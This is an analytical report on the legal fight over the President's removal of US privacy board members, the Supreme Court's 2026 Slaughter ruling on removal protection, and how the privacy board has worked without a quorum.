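Walton then held that the restriction was constitutional. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to restrict the removal of members of the Federal Trade Commission, which it regarded as an expert body that assisted Congress and the courts. Walton reasoned that the privacy board was similar in design and exercised no more executive power than the commission, since the board cannot make rules, punish anyone or issue a subpoena.

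LeBlanc and Felten still had to prove irreparable harm to get their jobs back, the test that the inspectors general would fail four months later. Lost pay did not help their case, because part-time members earn a modest sum for each day worked and both men earned more elsewhere. Walton found irreparable harm in the loss of their right to do the work and in the damage to the board, which could no longer issue reports or formal advice.

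In the inspectors general's case, Judge Reyes considered the 30 days of employment that each plaintiff had lost, whereas Walton considered what had happened to the board. The facts partly explain the difference, since an inspector general's staff can carry on under an acting head, but a board that needs three members can do little with one. Walton had also found a right to serve a full term, while Reyes was dealing with a right to a month's notice.

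### Reinstatement through subordinates

Walton put LeBlanc and Felten back to work without ordering the president to do anything. He first declared their terminations void. On that view they had never stopped being members, so Trump did not need to appoint them again. In practice, they still needed email accounts, access to the offices, staff who would work for them, and recognition of their votes.

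Trump's subordinates controlled all of these, so the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied to the board, Williams, Morse and the board's executive director, Jenny Fitzpatrick, together with the people who worked for them. It barred them from treating the two men as removed or preventing them from doing their jobs. It did not apply to the president, although he was a defendant. In Felten's case, the order lasted only until the Senate confirmed a successor or his extra year ended.

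Walton relied on *Swan v. Clinton* (1996), in which the D.C. Circuit said a court could restore an official in practice by directing subordinates to treat him as a member. He also cited the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which upheld an order against the Secretary of Commerce. Walton added that if a higher court ruled out an injunction, he would consider a writ of mandamus appropriate. This older kind of order compels an official to perform a legal duty and would have had much the same effect.

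The government objected that only the president can appoint board members, so an order to reinstate them was in effect an order to him. This is partly right, since Morse and Williams had acted on his behalf. But if courts could not direct the people who carry out a removal, they could do little except award money to enforce any limit on it.

The D.C. Circuit has since upheld an order of this kind. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Pillard (2026) ruled that a court may forbid officials to carry out an illegal dismissal, in this case that of Michael Abramowitz, head of the government broadcaster Voice of America.

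Walton's order covered the board and the White House personnel office but not the intelligence agencies, which hold the secret files the board reviews. If an agency had refused to show LeBlanc a document on the ground that he was no longer a member, he would probably have had to go back to court.

### The appeal and its suspension

The government appealed and asked for a stay, which would suspend the order during the appeal. On 22 May, the day after Walton's ruling, the Supreme Court had strengthened the government's position in *Trump v. Wilcox*. It suspended orders that had kept in office removed members of two agencies that handle labour disputes and civil service appeals. The Court reasoned that the government suffers more when a removed officer keeps exercising executive power than the officer suffers from being kept out.

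Walton, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, refused the stay on 29 May. He wrote in his opinion that *Wilcox* did not apply because it involved agencies with "considerable executive power". The privacy board can only make recommendations, which Congress and the president are free to ignore. If the government eventually won, there would be no payments or regulations to undo.

On 1 July three judges of the D.C. Circuit, all Trump appointees, disagreed and suspended the order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. They reasoned that board members are principal officers because they report only to the president, and that a president may generally remove such officers at will. A statute can restrict that power only in "very clear and explicit language", a phrase from a 1903 case that the Supreme Court had repeated four days before the panel ruled. The judges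 found no such language in the board's statute.

The judges also rejected the argument that the law implied protection from removal. In their view, the Supreme Court has inferred such protection only for bodies that decide cases, like the commission in *Wiener*, whereas the privacy board analyses and advises. They followed *Wilcox* on the question of harm and saw no reason to treat this board differently. LeBlanc and Felten had stressed the board's loss of its quorum, but the judges noted that the officials in *Wilcox* had made similar arguments and the Supreme Court had still ruled against them.

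The panel's three-page order did not discuss the 2007 changes. *Severino* had left room for implied protection where a body has "quasi-legislative" functions, such as investigating on behalf of Congress, but the panel, without explaining why, narrowed this to bodies that decide cases. It also did not answer Walton's point that reinstating people who can only give advice does the government little harm. However, judges often write stay orders briefly, and a stay is a prediction about who will win, so the panel did not finally decide what the statute means.

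On 18 July the full court declined to reconsider. Its order, reproduced in the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), gives no reasons and records no dissent. The court had scheduled argument for 28 October, but on 1 October it took the case off the calendar to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal later resumed, and in November 2026 James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, still urged the judges to protect the board.

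Felten's extra year expired on 29 January 2026, while the case was on hold, so he no longer has a claim to his seat even if the courts rule for him. LeBlanc could still win, but he and Williams would be the only two members, one short of a quorum unless the Senate confirmed somebody else.

### Which reading is stronger

Walton probably understood better what Congress was trying to do in 2007. Nearly every change legislators made gave the board more independence from the president, and it is hard to believe they were content to let him dismiss all the members of one party by email.

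The appeals panel nevertheless has the better reading of the law. Deleting the "pleasure" clause returned the board to the ordinary rule that the president can remove his appointees. Walton himself accepted that the text did not restrict removal. His argument from the board's function depends on extending *Wiener* from people who decide claims to people who write reports, and the Supreme Court is plainly unwilling to extend it.

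The best reply is that a careful drafter in 2007 could have thought a removal clause unnecessary, because courts had for years assumed that members of similar commissions were protected even when the statute was silent on removal. But a clause would have taken one sentence, and if Congress left it out to avoid losing votes, a court should not add it.

Walton was more convincing than the panel on harm. Letting two part-time advisers keep writing reports during the appeal would have harmed the president very little, while keeping them out deprived the board of most of its functions during the one year when it could otherwise have counted on a quorum.

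### What a drafter can learn

Because the board's statute did not address removal, LeBlanc and Felten had to prove that they were protected from removal before they could defend that protection. A law creating a similar body should state who may remove a member and on what grounds, and that any other removal has no effect.

Unlike the privacy board's law, the law in the Voice of America case explicitly restricts removal. Congress passed the restriction after the head of the broadcaster's parent agency dismissed several broadcasting chiefs in 2020. It requires a majority vote of a separate advisory board before anyone can remove such a chief. Trump later fired six of that board's seven members, which left it unable to vote to remove Abramowitz, the Voice of America's director, and the courts blocked his dismissal. The lack of a quorum protected him, whereas at the privacy board it was the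 main damage. People drafting a law can decide in advance which effect a vacancy will have. Courts might not uphold the same rule for privacy board members, though, because they answer only to the president, while Abramowitz worked under an agency head.

Because members can stay for only one year after their terms expire, a president can empty a board by nominating nobody. Members could be allowed to remain until the Senate confirms their successors, although some would then serve for many years beyond their terms. Reserving at least two seats for people outside the president's party would do more to keep such people on the board than capping each party's seats, provided the board could not act for long while the reserved seats were empty.

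Walton's method of reinstatement would work better if the statute assigned duties to particular officials. The statute could require the executive director to maintain a member's accounts and staff, and each agency to keep providing files, until a court has ruled on a disputed removal. A judge could then order those officials to perform duties Congress had specified.

None of this would have settled whether the Constitution allows protection from removal. The Federal Trade Commission's statute contained an express removal clause, and Trump dismissed a commissioner anyway.

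## What the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling leaves of removal protection

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute he could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her seat back. The Supreme Court ruled against her on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding 6–3 that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

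The FTC writes rules for businesses, sues them and wins large penalties, while the privacy board does none of this. The justices did not decide whether Congress may still protect from removal officials who only inspect the government and report what they find, and the future of protected cleared oversight depends largely on the answer.

### From Myers to Humphrey's Executor

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials, but impeachment is the only way it gives to remove them. The First Congress debated this gap in 1789, when it created a department of foreign affairs. Some members thought the Senate should approve removals. Others thought Congress could give the power to whomever it liked. James Madison argued that the president already had it, because Article II gives him "the executive Power". The House deleted a clause that made the secretary "removable by the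 President", since it might imply that Congress was granting the power, and substituted wording that assumed the president already had it. Congress then did the same for the departments of War and the Treasury, in what lawyers call the Decision of 1789.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court turned that decision into a constitutional rule. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster. Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for back pay. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, rejected the claim. He reasoned that because a president cannot execute the laws alone, the president must be free to choose the people who act for him and to dismiss those he can no longer answer for.

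Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court made a large exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without alleging any fault. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They reasoned that the president had no claim to control the FTC's members because the agency exercised "no part of the executive power". It was helping Congress when it investigated a subject and reported its findings there, and helping the courts when it recommended a remedy to a judge. Its charges against companies were partly legislative work and partly judicial.

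This was an odd description of an agency that prosecuted companies, and the Court gradually abandoned it. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is an executive task, and in 1983 that an agency exercises executive power when it regulates private conduct. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree". It refused to extend the exception to an accounting regulator in 2010 and to the single director of the consumer finance bureau in 2020. By 2025 *Humphrey's Executor* clearly protected the FTC and not much else, but Congress had created dozens of boards in reliance on it.

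### The majority's reasoning

Chief Justice John Roberts began the Court's opinion in *Slaughter* with the framers' choice of a single president over the executive councils that most states had in the 1780s. Voters can hold one person responsible more easily than a council whose members can blame one another. Roberts argued that officials below the president exercise the president's power, not their own, so the president must be able to remove them and a statute cannot take that ability away.

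Roberts found the FTC an easy case. It makes binding rules, judges alleged violations in its own tribunal, and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. He considered all of this executive power. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that judges uphold any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts replied that this test had no stopping point, since Congress could then take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

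The Supreme Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor* except the proposition that an agency exercising no executive power at all need not be subject to the president's removal power.

The ruling leaves the agencies in place. The Court's practice has been to strike out an unconstitutional removal clause and keep the rest of the law in force. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, worried in a separate opinion that Congress may have given these agencies such broad powers only because it thought the president could not direct them, and now he can. Similarly, if a court struck out the removal protection for a cleared oversight board with wide access to intelligence files, the board would keep its access and the president could decide who used it.

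### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she noted that no constitutional provision specifically addresses the removal of officers and that the Philadelphia convention did not debate it. She also argued that the majority passed over founders and later judges who disagreed with its account. Congress has created agencies with some independence since the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887. *A President Unbound*, a critique of the ruling, quotes her complaint that "140 years of consistent political practice" should have helped to settle the case.

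She also read the Decision of 1789 more narrowly. The House had asked whether the president could remove a secretary, not whether Congress could limit the grounds. Roberts answered that these are the same question, because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Madison's statement in the debate that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the removal power supports Roberts. But Madison led one faction, and votes on the heads of three cabinet departments are weak evidence about every board Congress might later create.

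The two sides also disagreed about early practice. Sotomayor cited three founding-era bodies that she considered partly independent, including one that supervised the Mint. Roberts replied that cabinet secretaries filled most of the seats on two of them and that the president could dismiss the members of all three. He answered the argument from the long practice since 1887 by noting that Congress had written nearly 300 legislative vetoes into law before the Court struck down that device in 1983.

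Her most practical objection was that the majority left too much unresolved. She asked what would happen to specialised courts, inferior officers and civil servants who exercise some executive power, and she predicted "chaos" in the lower courts.

### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in her job while she fights her dismissal. Trump had fired her over allegations about her mortgage applications, which he said were sufficient cause. The vote was 5–4, according to McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026).

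Roberts, who wrote both opinions, relied on history to distinguish the two agencies. The First and Second Banks of the United States influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades, and presidents did not fully control them. To the extent that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition, it may fall outside the rule in *Myers*. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should benefit, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble those banks. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) calls the account of the banks historically inaccurate.

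Commentators disagree about how much *Cook* settled. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court upheld the governors' for-cause protection. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case, and FindLaw adds that the Court left broader questions about the president's power over the Federal Reserve for later. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains that the government had asked only for permission to remove Cook while the lawsuit continued. That favours the narrower reading. Still, a hearing about cause would have been pointless if the president needed no cause, so the justices at least proceeded as though her protection was valid.

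The fired inspectors general (IGs) had also complained that they were removed without the required notice, but they did not get their jobs back. Cook's lack of a hearing mattered more because she might have won one, whereas notice could only have delayed the IGs' removal.

Cleared watchdogs will struggle to use the exception because neither the modern IGs nor the privacy board has an obvious founding-era predecessor comparable to a national bank.

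### Who should control a reviewer with secret access

The argument for presidential control is especially strong when the work is secret. If an official can read every file on an intelligence programme and nobody can dismiss her, she could pursue a mistaken theory for years, frighten officers out of lawful operations, or go easy on abuses by politicians she likes. Voters did not choose her, and they cannot judge her work because they cannot see it. If the president can dismiss her, voters at least know to hold the president responsible for keeping her. The Supreme Court wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

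Roberts also pointed out that officials whom the president cannot control often become more dependent on Congress, so they do not escape politics. Defenders of independent agencies tend to skip this point. A reviewer who relies on an intelligence committee for protection may start to reach the findings its chair wants.

Under for-cause protection, the president could still dismiss this official for leaking documents or neglecting her work, but not because a finding embarrassed him. She would only advise, so the president would remain fully responsible for the programme and for whether he follows her advice.

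Voters also need information before they can blame anyone. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's claim that a single executive gives the people two safeguards, the pressure of public opinion and the "opportunity of discovering" misconduct by those they trust. Voters are unlikely to discover misconduct in a secret programme unless somebody with a clearance looks for it and is free to report it. If the president dismisses that person before the report is finished, voters may learn of the firing but not what the person had found.

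Removal can also disable a whole institution. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) warns that a president can leave a board without a quorum, and argues that Trump paralysed the Election Assistance Commission by firing leaders who would not resign. McGraw Hill quotes Sotomayor, who had the same danger in mind when she wrote that the majority had given the president "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" he must carry out.

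The accountability argument is convincing for officials who give orders in the president's name, but much less so for reviewers, whose work allows other people to hold him accountable. Reviewers can still be useful even if the president can remove them. IGs never had for-cause protection, and many criticised the administrations they served. They relied on a custom that presidents kept the IGs they inherited, which no IG has been able to count on since January 2025.

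### Whether inspecting the government is executive power

Parts of the majority opinion support each answer, but its clearest test favours the reviewers. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". The privacy board has no powers of its own over companies, so its members could argue that they never act against private parties.

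Roberts also accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission, which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress may grant powers of the second kind to help it legislate. The Supreme Court added that Congress may have independent agencies if it wants them "to assist it with its functions". A board that studies surveillance programmes and reports to Congress twice a year seems to fit that description.

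The government can reply that acting against private parties is only one way to exercise executive power. An ambassador who negotiates a treaty plainly does the president's work without regulating any business. Roberts also wrote, immediately after allowing Congress its independent assistants, that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President". He described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" when criticising *Humphrey's Executor*.

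The two remarks about investigation are compatible if the purpose of an investigation matters. The FTC investigates a company to decide whether to prosecute it, while a congressional researcher investigates a subject so that Congress can decide whether to change the law. The privacy board does not fit neatly into either category, because it gathers facts for Congress but also advises the president and his agencies on how to run their programmes.

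The privacy board's position inside the executive branch is the greater obstacle to protecting its members from removal. *Humphrey's Executor* described an agency with "no place in the executive department", but Congress placed the board there in 2007. That placement weakens the members' claim to protection, though it also helps the board see agencies' internal deliberations. Congress could strengthen the claim by moving such a body into the legislative branch, but agencies would then have better grounds for refusing to give it files.

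A purely advisory body could still win a case over its members' removal protection. Five justices joined the part of the opinion that discusses *Buckley* and the Federal Reserve, which Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join. The three dissenters would allow Congress to protect far more powerful officials, so a future board would need the votes of two of those five justices as well as the dissenters' three.

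The lower courts have been less encouraging. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from dismissed or disciplined federal employees, so it mainly judges how the government treats its own staff. The D.C. Circuit upheld Trump's firing of one of the board's members, and the justices declined to review that decision the day after *Slaughter*, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. In October 2026 they also declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, a fired member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and both boards, unlike the privacy board, can issue binding orders. But the first case suggests that a board isn't exempt from the president's control merely because its work concerns the government itself.

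The case for removal protection is now fairly strong for a body that works only for Congress. The government probably has a slightly stronger argument against protecting a body that is in the executive branch and also advises the president.

### The privacy board's appeal

LeBlanc and Felten's case against the privacy board may not test the constitutional question, because the D.C. Circuit can decide it by finding that Congress never gave board members removal protection. The board's statute contains no removal clause. In August 2025 the Justice Department told the court that members have no clear statutory protection, and that it was implausible that Congress had created any when it rewrote the law in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

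The members' supporters also rely on the 2007 law. In September 2025, eleven lawmakers argued that Congress had put the board outside the White House's control and expanded its duties to Congress (MLex, *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will*, 2025). They wrote nine months before *Slaughter*, but their point about duties to Congress matters more since that ruling, because the surviving exception is for agencies without executive power. A board that mostly works for Congress has a stronger claim to that exception.

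In other respects *Slaughter* has weakened the two men's case. Judge Walton had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* to uphold their protection, so they now need another basis, and the passage about *Buckley* is the obvious one. Their argument that the statute implies protection depends on *Wiener*, the 1958 case about war claims. Roberts described the commission in that case as "solely adjudicatory" and the decision's constitutional analysis as one brisk paragraph. Gorsuch observed that some commissions without formal protection had been independent in practice "until today". These passages will make judges reluctant to infer protection from a statute that does not mention removal.

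The members still had no ruling on 13 November 2026, when James urged the court to protect the board and warned that the case could affect how other agencies operate. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of the same court was still considering Trump's removal of members of "two obscure government boards". The article's headline and summary do not name the boards, so it is unclear whether the privacy board is one of them.

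### Inferior officers

*Slaughter* concerned a principal officer, but many watchdogs could be inferior officers, whom Congress may allow a department head or a court to appoint. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has twice, almost a century apart, let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers, but that the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts those decisions in doubt.

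*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the closest precedent for protecting a reviewer of the executive branch. It upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a court-appointed prosecutor who investigated senior officials. If Congress could protect an official with the power to prosecute the president's own appointees, it should be able to protect one who only writes reports about them. But the Court has since described the *Morrison* exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

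*Slaughter* contains hints for both sides. Gorsuch described the holding as covering "principal officers". Roberts quoted the nineteenth-century justice Joseph Story, who thought that Congress could not limit removal, "at least" where it had no power to delegate the appointment. That qualification leaves room for limits on removing officers whom a department head appoints. But Roberts also approved of Madison's description of a chain of dependence running from "the lowest officers" up to the president.

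The D.C. Circuit had its first major chance to apply these hints on 10 November 2026, when it upheld the order protecting Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America. Judge Cornelia Pillard reasoned that the president controls Abramowitz indirectly, because he can remove the members of the advisory board and the board can remove Abramowitz. The legal scholar Jonathan Adler, in Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), objects that the president has this control only in theory. The board still has only one member, so it cannot act, and Abramowitz will keep his job if the Senate confirms nobody else.

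Adler's objection would be stronger if Trump had not emptied the other seats himself, but the weakness Adler sees in the ruling is real. Adler expects the administration to seek further review, which would give the justices a chance to reconsider *Morrison*. A watchdog whose protection depends on *Morrison* could lose that protection within a year or two.

The same dispute reaches ordinary government employees. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court that hears many federal employment cases, agreed to consider a challenge to firings that the administration had justified by citing Article II. Federal appeals courts normally assign cases to three-judge panels and reserve the full bench for the most important ones (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). The challenge concerns two immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, and the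 court planned to hear it in the autumn, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

The result could matter to a cleared watchdog as much as any ruling about its director, because most of the people who read the files or run the tests are career staff. If Article II overrides the civil service laws, an administration could keep the director and dismiss the analysts who wrote an unwelcome report. A narrower decision might rest on the fact that immigration judges decide cases on the government's behalf, which analysts do not do.

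### What an evaluator of military AI could expect

Congress could give for-cause protection to the head of a cleared AI evaluator that tests military systems and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress but cannot give orders to either. It could defend that protection under *Buckley* by arguing that the evaluator helps Congress do its own work. This argument is respectable, but the Supreme Court has not yet applied it to such a body. The government would answer that deciding how to test weapons is part of commanding the armed forces, and judges tend to defer to presidents on military matters.

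The evaluator's relationship with contractors could decide the case. Private companies build much of the software it would test. If it could compel a company to hand over a model, or fine one that refused, it would be acting against a private party and would lose its best argument. It would be safer if the Defense Department made cooperation a condition of the company's contract.

Congress could also make the head of the evaluator an inferior officer and rely on *Morrison*. The head would then need a supervisor below the president, most likely the Secretary of Defense, who would be responsible for the systems under test. Congress would be prudent to plan for a president who can remove the head at will, whichever option it chose.

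An evaluator that could block a system's deployment would have a much weaker claim to protection from removal. Deciding whether the armed forces may use a weapon is an exercise of executive power under almost any definition, and a veto would also stop a company from delivering its product. If the evaluator's members answered only to the president, they would be principal officers, and he could dismiss them under *Slaughter*.

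Making them inferior officers would shift the constitutional problem from their tenure to the finality of their decisions. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board’s Oversight Authority* (20 August 2026) considers a board that hears complaints from diplomats. The Secretary of State appoints its members but can remove them only for cause, and the board can reinstate a diplomat over the Secretary's objection. The office concluded that this arrangement is unconstitutional, relying on a 2021 decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, which requires a politically accountable officer to supervise how inferior officers use executive power. It advised that the State Department could, without new legislation, stop enforcing the provisions that make the board's decisions final, so that the Secretary or the president would have the last word.

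The Defense Department could treat a veto over deployment in the same way. A judge might disagree with the Office of Legal Counsel, but someone would first have to bring a case about a system that is probably secret. The opinion also emphasises the president's authority over foreign relations. In a dispute about weapons, government lawyers would presumably rely even more heavily on his role as commander in chief.

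A block that the Secretary can lift could still stop a programme manager or a commander from deploying a system that had failed its tests. It would also make the Secretary take the decision personally, so Congress would know whom to question if the system failed in use.

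## What a board can do without a quorum

The removals of January 2025 left the PCLOB sub-quorum, meaning that it still existed but had too few members to make official decisions. It needed three members and had one, Beth Williams. The board kept its cleared staff, and over the next 22 months they finished several projects that the full board had opened. Under the board's own rules, Williams alone decided whether to release the results.

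### How many departures disable a board

A board with m members in office and a quorum of q can no longer act once fewer than q members remain. This happens after m − q + 1 departures.

The PCLOB needs three members for a quorum, so a full board of five can lose two and still act. In January 2025 it had only four members, so losing two was enough to end its quorum, and Trump removed three.

Vacant seats and expiring terms lower the number of removals needed to deprive a board of its quorum. If a board has n seats and a quorum of q, with v seats vacant and the terms of e members about to run out, a president who appoints nobody has to remove only n − v − e − q + 1 people. In January 2025 the PCLOB, which has five seats and a quorum of three, had one vacancy, and its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had to leave by the 29th. Removing one other member was therefore enough (5 − 1 − 1 − 3 + 1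 = 1).

| State of the PCLOB | Members | Departures that disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Every seat filled | 5 | 3 |
| Inauguration, 20 January 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| After Franklin's last possible day, had Trump removed nobody | 3 | 1 |
| After Edward Felten's last possible day in January 2026, had Trump removed and appointed nobody | 2 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means that Trump could have disabled the board within a year by doing nothing.

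The law allows each party up to three seats, and three members make a quorum, so one party can run the board alone. A president who inherits a full board with three members from the other party can disable it by firing them. If his own party holds three seats, he can fire the other two members and the board can still issue official reports.

Restoring a quorum takes longer than removing members because the Senate must confirm each new member. A board with m members and a quorum of q needs q − m more, which for the PCLOB means two. Trump cannot restore the quorum with acting members because the law that lets presidents fill many senior posts temporarily does not cover the board.

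### What the rules allow

Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets the quorum but gives little detail about what the remaining members and staff may do without one. PCLOB's members supplied that detail in *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant*, a policy they adopted on 23 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election.

Under the policy, staff may keep requesting documents and interviewing officials for any project the board opened while it had a quorum. They may publish the result as a "Staff Report" if every remaining member approves and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it. They may also brief Congress. But nobody may issue advice or a report on behalf of the board, ask the Attorney General for a subpoena, or finalise an official policy. Instead of the board's twice-yearly report to Congress, staff send a short statement that there is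 no quorum.

The board cannot open new projects either. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Williams acknowledged this at a conference in February 2025 but said she could still "lay the groundwork" for them.

When the board lacks a quorum, the policy forbids staff to appeal to an agency's head if the agency withholds information. The board's general counsel has to negotiate with counterparts at the agency instead. This weakens the board's access to files because an agency that delays faces less pressure to hand them over.

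A lone member gains power inside the institution. She may advise the president and testify to Congress in her own name, as any member may. She also supervises the staff. Because the policy requires the remaining members' unanimous consent, she can block any report or stop staff from continuing a project. With no chair in office, she can also approve new hires. On a full board, her four colleagues could outvote her on most of these matters.

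The PCLOB has one remaining member. If that member leaves, staff would not be allowed to issue any oversight reports. An acting director would manage the office and could sign contracts below $500,000, but could not speak for the board on its oversight work.

The policy is an internal procedure that gives outsiders no legal rights. Someone who thought a staff report went beyond the original project could complain to Congress but could not sue to enforce the policy.

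### Earlier years without a quorum

The PCLOB has lacked a quorum for much of its existence. According to the dates of service in PCLOB's *Board Members*, the last members of the original White House board left in January 2008 and nobody joined the new independent board until August 2012, so the PCLOB had no members for more than four years.

The second gap began in January 2017, when two of the four members left. A third left in February, and Elisebeth Collins, a Republican, served alone until October 2018. The members had expected the gap and hurried to finish a classified study of the CIA and an assessment of President Obama's privacy rules for intelligence agencies, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

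Collins had fewer options than Williams has now. The chair had resigned in 2016, and POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate* explained that the board could not replace employees who left because only a chair could hire staff. Congress was debating Section 702 then as well, and Collins could offer only her own opinion. In The Day's *Watchdog board that keeps eye on US intelligence agencies barely functions*, people familiar with the board said it could no longer issue reports and had no executive director. In January 2018 Congress changed the law so that the remaining members could hire staff by unanimous vote when there was no chair.

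The third gap, from July 2021 to February 2022, was shorter and more productive. Felten and Travis LeBlanc were the only members, but staff made the recommendation about CIA searches that the agency later adopted. Staff work can therefore change how an agency behaves, at least when a senator publicly presses the point.

By December 2026 the current gap had lasted slightly longer than the one in 2017–18. Williams has argued that the board is in "a stronger position than ever before" to work through it. She is right about procedure, because she can hire and the policy lets staff publish. But no president had fired the missing members in the earlier gaps, so Felten and LeBlanc could approve criticism of the CIA in 2021 without having just seen colleagues dismissed.

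### What the board has produced since January 2025

PCLOB released a report on the terrorist watchlist in the week before it lost its quorum, as The Record noted at the time. The main items since then come from the board's press releases and its *Events and Press* page.

| Date | Work | In whose name |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Review of intelligence agencies' privacy rules for foreign surveillance | Staff |
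| November 2025 | Review of the FBI's use of publicly available information | Staff |
| December 2025 | Public forum on "debanking", the denial of bank accounts to customers | PCLOB event |
| Early 2026 | Op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702 | Williams |
| April 2026 | Report on Section 702 | Staff |
| Autumn 2026 | Report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats | Staff |

The privacy board could do more without a quorum than many people expected. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* reported in May 2025 that the board could neither open nor close projects. LeBlanc told Hendrix that it would not be able to produce a report on Section 702 for the 2026 debate. The board could not issue one, as he said, but its staff did.

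The reports sometimes criticise the agencies. The review of publicly available information accepted PCLOB staff's finding that the FBI builds privacy protections into every phase of its work, but the autumn report on terrorism threats concluded that the FBI's process lacks rigour and barely affects how it allocates resources. This serious criticism concerns the FBI's effectiveness more than people's privacy.

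Some work has had to wait. LeBlanc listed a project on the teams that question travellers at the border and collect data from their phones, but no report on it appears among the releases from December 2025 onwards. In PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the board also said it would wait for a quorum before reconsidering whether to use AI in its own work.

The larger problem will grow with time. Staff have been working through the surveillance projects that the old board opened in the autumn and December of 2024, and they cannot formally examine a programme that began in 2025 unless it falls within an existing project. A broad project leaves some room for this. Williams announced in February 2025 that the board's domestic terrorism work would cover whether the government's campaigns against disinformation had restricted Americans' speech, a favourite subject of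 the new administration. Staff must keep to the scope that the old board authorised, but the board has no other member to dispute Williams's reading of it.

### Who sits on the board now

Williams appears to be the only member. The board's news page mentions no other member in any entry up to autumn 2026. Its membership page still lists Felten and LeBlanc as serving, but that page is out of date. The news page also mentions no nomination, but this is weaker evidence than the absence of new members because the White House announces nominations.

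### Data transfers from Europe

European law lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, largely because of American surveillance. The current arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. The US government has put the annual trade covered by the framework at $7 trillion, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Swire Submits Amicus Brief*.

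The framework relies on Executive Order 14086, which President Biden issued in 2022. The order restricts how intelligence agencies intercept communications and creates a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. It also encourages the PCLOB to check the agencies' new rules, recommend judges for the court and review the complaints process. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Hendrix that the Commission's decision approving the framework mentions the board 31 times and stresses its independence.

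LeBlanc predicted that Europeans would no longer trust the board's reports if members could lose their jobs for displeasing the president. Nojeim thought that without a quorum the board could not do what it was expected to do under the framework.

The board has done part of the job. Its members voted in autumn 2024 to open the project, Williams told an audience the following year, and staff published their review of the agencies' rules in September 2025. According to a PCLOB (2025) press release, the review fulfilled the board's public commitment and left the complaints process for a later report. The framework was evidently still operating in July 2026, 18 months after the removals, when Williams met Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for justice, to discuss the board's continuing role.

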